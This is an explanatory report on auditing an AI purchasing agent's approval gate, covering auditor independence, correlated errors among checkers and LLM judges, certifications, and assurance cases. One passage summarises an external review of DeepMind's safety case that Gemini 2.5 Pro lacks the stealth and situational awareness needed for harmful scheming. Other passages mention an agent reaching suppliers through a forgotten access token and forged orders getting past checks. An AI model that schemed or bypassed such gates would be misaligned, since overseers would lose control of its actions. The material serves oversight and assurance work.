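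The US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the delegation scheme did not ensure that Boeing's authorised staff were independent enough. Senate Commerce Committee staff, whose inquiry began with whistleblower reports, found that Boeing had also inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure, which were part of recertifying the aircraft after the crashes.

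Boeing's engineers had better access to the details than the FAA's independent staff, but they depended on Boeing for their jobs. Reviews of the purchasing gate could have the same problem. Suppose an outside reviewer approves the risk score for packaging orders. Six months later the company extends it to solvents, and a month after that it raises the threshold to shorten the buyers' queue. Each change has a correctly completed form, but nobody has checked whether the looser threshold is safe for solvents. To prevent this, the company should keep one current description of the whole gate and have the gate reviewed again for each new use.

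### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The best evidence on how auditors are paid comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The system had formal safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, nobody could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose the right to practise for a false report. But auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements properly.

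For a random half of the plants, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways. They assigned each plant's auditor at random. A central fund paid a fixed fee that covered the cost of honest work. A technical agency repeated some of the measurements without warning, and auditors knew there was a 20% chance of this. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard. The new arrangement cut false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come merely from using better auditors. The plants also reduced their emissions, and the dirtiest plants reduced them the most.

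This is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt an audit and that reform can work. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so the effect of random assignment without the repeat measurements is unknown. Auditors in another industry may also be more honest to begin with.

Repeat measurements would be fairly easy to adapt to a gate, since a second team can rerun a sample of the reviewer's test orders. If each review had a 20% chance of being rechecked, a reviewer with ten clients would have an 89% chance of at least one recheck (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The drug manufacturer can't set up a central fund by itself, but its board could choose the reviewer instead of leaving the choice to the purchasing department, agree the fee before work starts, and pay someone else to do the rechecks.

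### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to get independence of method through N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority's answer. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested in the 1980s whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

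However, at least two versions failed together on each of 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. Versions from different universities shared failures too. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

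Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. They concluded that several versions may still be useful, but that engineers shouldn't calculate reliability as if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify that assumption at the extremely high reliability that life-critical systems need.

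In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programming agents, using the original specification and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Using different languages didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

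Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which Ron and colleagues consider strong support for the method. But one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs. Voting therefore seems to protect well against one bad program but poorly against a misunderstanding that many programs share.

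### One language model as a check on another

Adding a second language model to a gate is much cheaper for a company than adding a second team of people. The second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

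Shared errors also distort test results. If a company uses one model to mark another's answers, the marker will accept any wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that markers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Larger panels add surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per case. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

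*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. The majority was right in 72.0% of cases, and the best single model in 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree about these cases too, and the panel included models as old as GPT-4o, so current models may do better on clearer questions.

For a gate, the important figure is how often two checks miss the same bad order. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

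P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false allow rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. Suppose the purchasing company adds a second model and releases an order only if both checks pass it. Each check alone would release 10% of the 2,000 bad orders, or 200 a year.

| Correlation between misses | Bad orders that both checks release |
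|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20 |
| 0.26 | 67 |
| 0.36 | 85 |
| 1 (identical) | 200 |

The table's two middle values come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open-weight models on judging true and false statements. The average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. These figures come from the models' internal activations, but the models' written answers had a similar average correlation of 0.25. The numbers for purchasing could be quite different, so the table is only an illustration. In this example, a second model would be well worth having, but a vendor who multiplied the two error rates would promise 20 bad orders a year when the company should expect more than 60.

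Choosing a checker from another model family did not reliably reduce shared errors in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements with one method of reading the activations and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The checkers' accuracy mattered at least as much as their family. Using a different kind of model may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by Jev, one of the models in the comparison built specifically for making decisions.

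An auditor should therefore ask for the measured rate at which both checks miss the same orders. The company can find some of these shared misses without knowing the right answers by adapting a method from Gorbett and colleagues. It would submit two orders that differ only in the grade of solvent, for a recipe that allows only one of the two grades. If both models release both orders, they must have missed the same wrong order. The method gives only a minimum count of shared misses, since it can't detect when both models release the wrong order and hold the right one.

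Checks that use different information are more likely to fail on different orders. For example, a fixed rule can compare the grade with the recipe, a buyer can phone the supplier, and the laboratory can test what arrives. Even these checks can share a weakness, because the rule and the laboratory will both accept the wrong solvent if the recipe is wrong.

### Certificates and audits on offer in late 2026

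ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which a company controls its use of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. A certifier would check whether the purchasing company has a sound procedure for managing its agent's risks and follows it, but would not have to measure the gate's false allow rate.

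A company could therefore hold a valid certificate while its gate released 17% of bad orders, if it had assessed and accepted that risk under its own procedure. The certificate is still useful, because a company with poor change control can't keep its gate in the state it tested. But an auditor can't use it in place of test results.

In October 2026, the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The review combines SOC 2, under which accountants report on a service provider's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes technical tests. A general review of business risk may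 still provide little evidence about solvents. The auditor should check which tests the reviewers ran, and whether any of them involved a wrong grade, a forged message or a split order.

Other schemes assess the companies that develop the models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. At AAL-1, the lowest level and, in their view, the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them and can mainly comment on particular systems. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, such as METR and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting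 Company, so they have an interest in more auditing.

Some evaluators now work inside AI developers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators may learn a great deal about the language model behind the purchasing agent, but their work doesn't cover the drug manufacturer's threshold, supplier list or tools.

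There may be too few qualified reviewers to meet demand. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it. The roadmap, published by a government that left office in 2026, is a plan for developing that market and contains no test that an auditor could apply to a gate.

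### What a reviewer of the gate needs

The purchasing company will probably have to commission its own review of the gate and write the reviewer's access into the contract. The table pairs each kind of access with a mistake it could reveal.

| Access | Mistake that it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The gate's code and settings | A forgotten exception for urgent orders |
| The agent's prompts and tool descriptions | A supplier rule that exists only as an instruction to the model |
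| Every threshold since launch, with dates and reasons | A limit that a manager raised after complaints about delays |
| Raw results of every test, including failed runs | A check that passed on its twentieth attempt |
| Logs and purchasing records | An order that reached the supplier without going through the gate |
| Private interviews with buyers and engineers | Buyers who approve everything when the queue is long |
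| A working copy of the gate for new tests | A kind of forgery that the company never tested |

The working copy matters most for the learned check, because reading its code reveals little. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should set their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones the company selected. For the purchasing gate, the reviewer could collect 299 independent bad orders, enough to rule out a false allow rate of 1% if the check stops them all. Keeping these orders secret would prevent the developers from tuning the next version to them.

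An outside vendor that hosts the risk model may refuse to reveal the model's prompts or change history. The reviewer can still test the model from outside, but the conclusion applies only to the model's behavior on the days of the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. The purchasing company could have its software mark a review as expired whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes.

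The reviewer must also be free to report a bad result. A company that hires several reviewers and shows the auditor only the best report gains the same unfair advantage as one that repeats a test until the gate passes. If a bad gate has a 5% chance of passing one review by luck, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A drug manufacturer could achieve much the same by telling its regulator about each review before the review begins.

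Full publication could help forgers by revealing the exact threshold and which messages got through. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the complete report to the board and, in some cases, the regulator, while outsiders get a shorter version. The contract should specify in advance what the company may remove from that version. The company could reasonably remove the threshold and the wording of successful forgeries, but not the error rates or the number of cases used to calculate them.

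## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

Besides the reviewer's report, an auditor may have hazard lists, proofs, test results and logs. The auditor has to judge whether these items together show that the purchasing agent is acceptably safe. An assurance case, which many industries call a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

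*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after a fire at the Windscale reactor site. Regulators set goals, and operators had to show how they met them. Offshore oil and railways later adopted safety cases too, as did high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire.

### The parts of a case

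A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and an argument is the reasoning by which lower-level claims or evidence establish it. Context defines the terms and identifies the system they refer to. An assumption is a statement the author relies on without supporting it.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most widely used way to draw such a case, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*. It gives each part its own name and shape:

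| Part | Name and shape in GSN | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal, a rectangle | At most 650 unsuitable orders go out in a year |
| Argument | Strategy, a parallelogram | Consider each way that an unsuitable order could go out |
| Evidence | Solution, a circle | Results of a test on 1,000 bad orders |
| Context | Context, a rounded rectangle | Version 2.4 of the gate, with the current buyers |
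| Assumption | Assumption, an oval | The agent proposes at most 2,000 unsuitable orders a year |

In this notation, an arrow with a solid head points from a claim to whatever supports it, and an arrow with a hollow head points to the claim's context. A hollow diamond under a claim marks it as unfinished. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues point out in *Combining Software Evidence* that such a notation helps developers identify the evidence they need and helps reviewers check whether it is complete.

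### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a recorded reason why a step in the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is an argument that a claim is false. For example, a review of past orders might show that 900 bad orders went out last year. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if buyers had already caught all 1,000 test orders, the test would be poor evidence about the orders that nobody caught.

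In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby set out a stricter version of the method that makes defeaters central. Where possible, the subclaims in each step must guarantee the claim above them. The company must answer every defeater, or accept it as a residual doubt and show that the remaining risk is negligible. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion.

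*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides the use of evidence into two steps. The first establishes what was measured, such as "the risk check stopped 830 of 1,000 bad test orders". The second uses that measurement to support a more useful claim, such as "the check will stop at least 81% of bad orders next year". A sideclaim records the conditions for the second step, which in this example is that the test orders resemble next year's orders. Much of the doubt in a case tends to be about sideclaims, so an auditor should look for them first.

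To judge how strongly evidence *E* supports a claim *C*, an assessor can compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

P(*E*, given *C*) ÷ P(*E*, given not *C*)

Suppose a year without complaints has a probability of 90% with a good gate and 80% with a bad one. The ratio is only about 1.1, so a year without complaints is very weak evidence that the gate is good. Stopping 299 independent bad orders in a row is much stronger evidence. A check with a false allow rate of 0.01% has a 97% chance of doing this, while one with a rate of 1% has a 5% chance, which is a ratio of about 20.

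### A case for the purchasing agent

Suppose the company decides it can tolerate 650 unsuitable orders a year, out of the 2,000 its agent proposes. That limit might be reasonable for repeated orders, which mostly waste money, but materials that go into medicines would need a separate, much lower limit and a further subclaim about the laboratory's tests.

An unsuitable order could go out because the rules permit it, it bypasses the gate, the code applies a rule wrongly, the risk score is too low, or a buyer approves it. A later change could also make the evidence about any of these outdated. The case therefore needs six subclaims. For each one, the table gives the evidence an auditor should request and the defeater that seems hardest to answer.

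| Subclaim | Evidence for any gate | Further evidence if a failure could injure a patient | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules are right | A hazard list, with each hazard traced to a rule or another safeguard | A separate hazard analysis by outsiders, buyers and laboratory staff | A harmful series of orders satisfies every rule |
| The gate is always consulted | A comparison of all purchasing records with the gate's log | Attempts by outside testers to order with every password the agent can read | The agent finds a forgotten access token |
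| The fixed rules are correct | Tests of all eight combinations of conditions and of values around each limit | A proof covering every possible order, and tests that catch deliberately planted faults | The code is right but the approved list is wrong |
| The learned check errs within its bound | Both error rates, with the number of cases and a threshold chosen before the test | A separate bound for each dangerous kind of order, tested on cases that the developers have never seen | The test orders lack the mistakes that everybody misses |
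| Buyers catch what the gate escalates | Detection rates for planted bad orders, by workload and deadline | Planted orders every week, and a second approver for critical materials | The queue has grown since the test |
| Changes trigger retesting | A dated list of versions, each with its test results | Software that blocks an untested version, and a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes | The vendor alters a hosted model without notice |

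For each row of the table, an auditor can ask for the evidence and then for the company's answer to the defeater. In the fourth row, a good answer would be that many of the test orders came from a random review of released orders, not just that the test set is comprehensive.

Severity changes how much evidence each subclaim needs, but the argument still has to be complete. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on sound logic at every level and relax only the thresholds for evidence and rigour. A company whose agent orders office paper could test its risk check on fewer cases, but it couldn't leave out the subclaim that the gate is always consulted.

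The auditor should also challenge the list of six subclaims. For example, it omits the case where someone changes an order after a buyer has approved it. The company could add a seventh subclaim, or have the purchasing system reject any order that differs from the approved one.

### When error rates add and when they multiply

The gate and the buyers are successive checks, but their error rates largely add up, because the buyers never see an order that the gate releases. If the gate releases a share *g* of bad orders and the buyers approve a share *b* of those they receive, then

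share of bad orders that go out = *g* + (1 − *g*)*b*

With the lenient setting, *g* is 17% and *b* is 10.4%, which gives the earlier total of 513 orders, or 25.6%.

Both rates are estimates. Suppose *g* comes from a test on 1,000 bad orders and *b* from 200 planted ones. The 95% upper limits are then about 19% and 14%, which give a total of about 607 orders. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most 10%, whether or not the two errors are independent. The company can therefore claim with about 90% confidence that at most 650 bad orders go out, provided the other subclaims and the assumption of 2,000 bad proposals hold.

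Multiplication becomes relevant when two checks examine the same order and either one can stop it. Suppose two such checks each miss 1% of bad orders. A vendor might multiply the rates and promise that both will miss only 0.01%. The table shows how much that depends on which orders they miss:

| Overlap between the misses | Both miss | Bad orders a year, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
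| Only as much as chance would produce | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| Half of each check's misses are the same very good forgeries | about 0.5% | 10 |
| Complete | 1% | 20 |

In the third row, 0.5% of bad orders are forgeries so good that both checks always miss them. Even if the checks are independent on all other orders, the joint miss rate is fifty times the product of the individual miss rates. Such overlap is likely, since researchers have repeatedly measured shared errors between separately built checkers. If nobody has measured the overlap, the only safe figure for the joint miss rate is the lower of the two individual rates, here 1%.

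A formula that is always correct is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

To use it, the company has to test the second check on orders that the first one missed. The second check's catch rate on those orders can be very different from its overall catch rate. Anthropic's human testers, for example, stopped 13.6% of all dangerous commands but only 5% of those that the automated gate had missed.

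### Can an assessor put a number on the whole case?

Confidence in a claim is an assessor's own probability that the claim is true, not the failure rate that the claim may be about. All six subclaims have to hold, so the doubts about them can add up. In the worst case, an assessor who is 95% sure of each subclaim can be only 70% sure that all six hold (100% − 6 × 5%). To be 95% sure of all six without knowing how the doubts are related, the assessor would need to be more than 99% sure of each subclaim on average.

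Several researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve and found little evidence that any gave trustworthy results. For most proposals, the only evidence was an example with a plausible answer. The main additional evidence came from an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway constructed cases in which nine of the techniques gave implausible answers.

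A common failure was to hide a serious gap among many strong claims. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in five of the purchasing subclaims but only 10% confident that the agent can't bypass the gate. The average is 81%, although the case has probably failed. When Graydon and Holloway tested one published technique by cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

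Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using Assurance 2.0 check the logic and deal with defeaters before calculating anything, so they would reject a case with a 10% subclaim at that stage. This answers the extreme examples well, but it relies on assessors recognising a weak subclaim without numbers.

Their own method can also give odd results. In one example, assessors are 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines code without running it. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the doubts multiply:

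1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5%

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the evidence is independent and diverse enough, and get about 89.5%. They conclude that diverse evidence adds little when that confidence is low. But testing alone gave 95%, so by this calculation, adding a second source of favourable evidence made the claim less credible. If the independence assumption fails, the assessors still have their test results, so their confidence should not fall below 95%.

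Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples, but it has not yet been tested with the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway demand. An auditor can still use the numbers to find the weakest part of a case and decide where more evidence would help most, but a calculated result of 95% is not a good enough reason to approve the purchasing agent.

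### The Nimrod: a safety case that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case meant to identify such dangers. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, called that case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

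*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Nimrod safety case failed. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the whole case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The staff who flew and maintained the Nimrods took no part in it, and few knew it existed. The finished case left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. People assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a formality.

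The same could happen at the drug manufacturer. Consultants might write 300 pages on the purchasing gate without speaking to a buyer, then draw a large diagram in which every box is green. Haddon-Cave warns that GSN charts can become too complex and can lead the people who draw them to the answer they wanted.

He nevertheless considered safety cases invaluable and recommended keeping them, but making them shorter, with the organisation writing them itself and front-line staff helping to maintain them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to discourage authors from assuming safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that the Ministry of Defence, among others, later rejected risk cases. The advice about who should write the case seems more important than the name. An auditor can quickly check whether it has been followed by asking a buyer which part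 of the case depends on buyers' work and what would make that part untrue.

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, has suggested that companies favour this kind of regulation for commercial reasons. Wilkinson replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that complying is neither cheap nor easy and makes operators take much more responsibility. But the Nimrod safety case was also expensive, so a high cost does not show that a safety case is good. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, acknowledge that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that the approach works. Industries have adopted it because it seems sensible.

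### Confirmation bias and an outside review

People who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, so they tend to notice evidence that supports this conclusion. To counter this, supporters of Assurance 2.0 recommend actively searching for defeaters and writing counter-cases, which argue that the system is not safe enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists the authors' personal bias as a possible defeater.

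A recent review shows what such a search can find. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The two main steps of the argument were that a scheming model would need both great skill at acting unnoticed and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests indicated Gemini lacked these abilities.

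*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of about four person-months in which the reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Against the first step of the case's argument, they cited Knight Capital's trading losses and the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, where a single change caused enormous damage without anyone hiding anything. They also found that the case didn't define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" included tools and memory. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked great stealth on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack it in real use.

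These are substantial findings, and several would apply to an agent's gate. But the review wasn't an independent test of Assurance 2.0, because Bloomfield helped to create the method and no comparison team reviewed the case without it. The reviewers also had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had answers to some of their questions. They considered DeepMind's case unusually explicit for the AI industry, which made many of their objections possible.

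### Adapting assurance cases to AI

DeepMind's case concerned a model, but an auditor of the purchasing agent has to assess a whole system. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people often draw a system's boundary too narrowly, around the algorithm alone. For the purchasing agent, the boundary should include the buyers, the staff who maintain the approved list, and the way the vendor delivers updates.

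The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) is a template for such wider cases. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values, "integrated" means connecting technical and social questions, and "grounded" means using established safety practice. It has four parts, which would divide the purchasing case as follows:

| Part of the BIG argument | Question for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
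| Ethics | Does a stricter gate unfairly exclude small suppliers? |
| System safety | Do the gate, buyers and laboratory together control the hazards? |
| Model built for one purpose | Does the risk score meet its error bound? |
| General-purpose model | What can the language model do wrong, and how well do its built-in safeguards work? |

Habli and colleagues illustrate the template with examples from several fields, but they don't report a trial of whether it improves decisions. The template may be most useful to an auditor for preventing a vendor's assurance case for the language model from being used in place of the company's case for the agent.

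Feakins and colleagues add that developers of the most advanced AI models tend to start the safety case when they are ready to release the model. In older industries, engineers start the case with the design and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, so successful tests are only part of the argument for its safety. The purchasing company should therefore write its top claim before it chooses a threshold, while the design is still easy to change.

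Keeping a case current is harder when a model may change every few months. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends monitoring the case during operation, because its assumptions about the surroundings may stop being true. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes software that automates much of the work. It stores each safety result in a standard record with the property, the measurement, its value, the conditions and a cryptographic hash of the tested component. It then rebuilds the case at each release and blocks any version that breaks the company's policy. Zhao demonstrated this with a prototype and one case study.

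For the purchasing agent, such software could stop a new risk model from going live without a test result, but it couldn't check whether the test orders were realistic. Its rules for combining results also need review. In one of Zhao's examples, two models that vote together score 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair 0.6. If the pair is right only when both models are right, the true figure could be as low as 0.4, because their mistakes might not overlap.

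A language model might help review the argument itself. Yu and colleagues had four models produce 960 reviews of four assurance cases. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, correctly reported that the case for a drug infusion pump contained no evidence for the claim that the pump prevents overdoses. A duplicate label led Gemini 2.0 Flash to report wrongly that another claim in the same case had no support. All four models sometimes invented problems or missed real ones, and the researchers concluded that people still have to refine the reviews.

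The four models in the study barely agreed with one another. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, depending on the criterion and the instructions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Such scores can be misleadingly low when most ratings are close together, as they were here. Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better. A company could test one on its own case by deleting a piece of evidence or adding a false assumption, then checking whether the model detects the change. An inexpensive model that suggests twenty defeaters is useful even if fifteen are wrong, as long as someone who understands purchasing examines all twenty and keeps looking for others.
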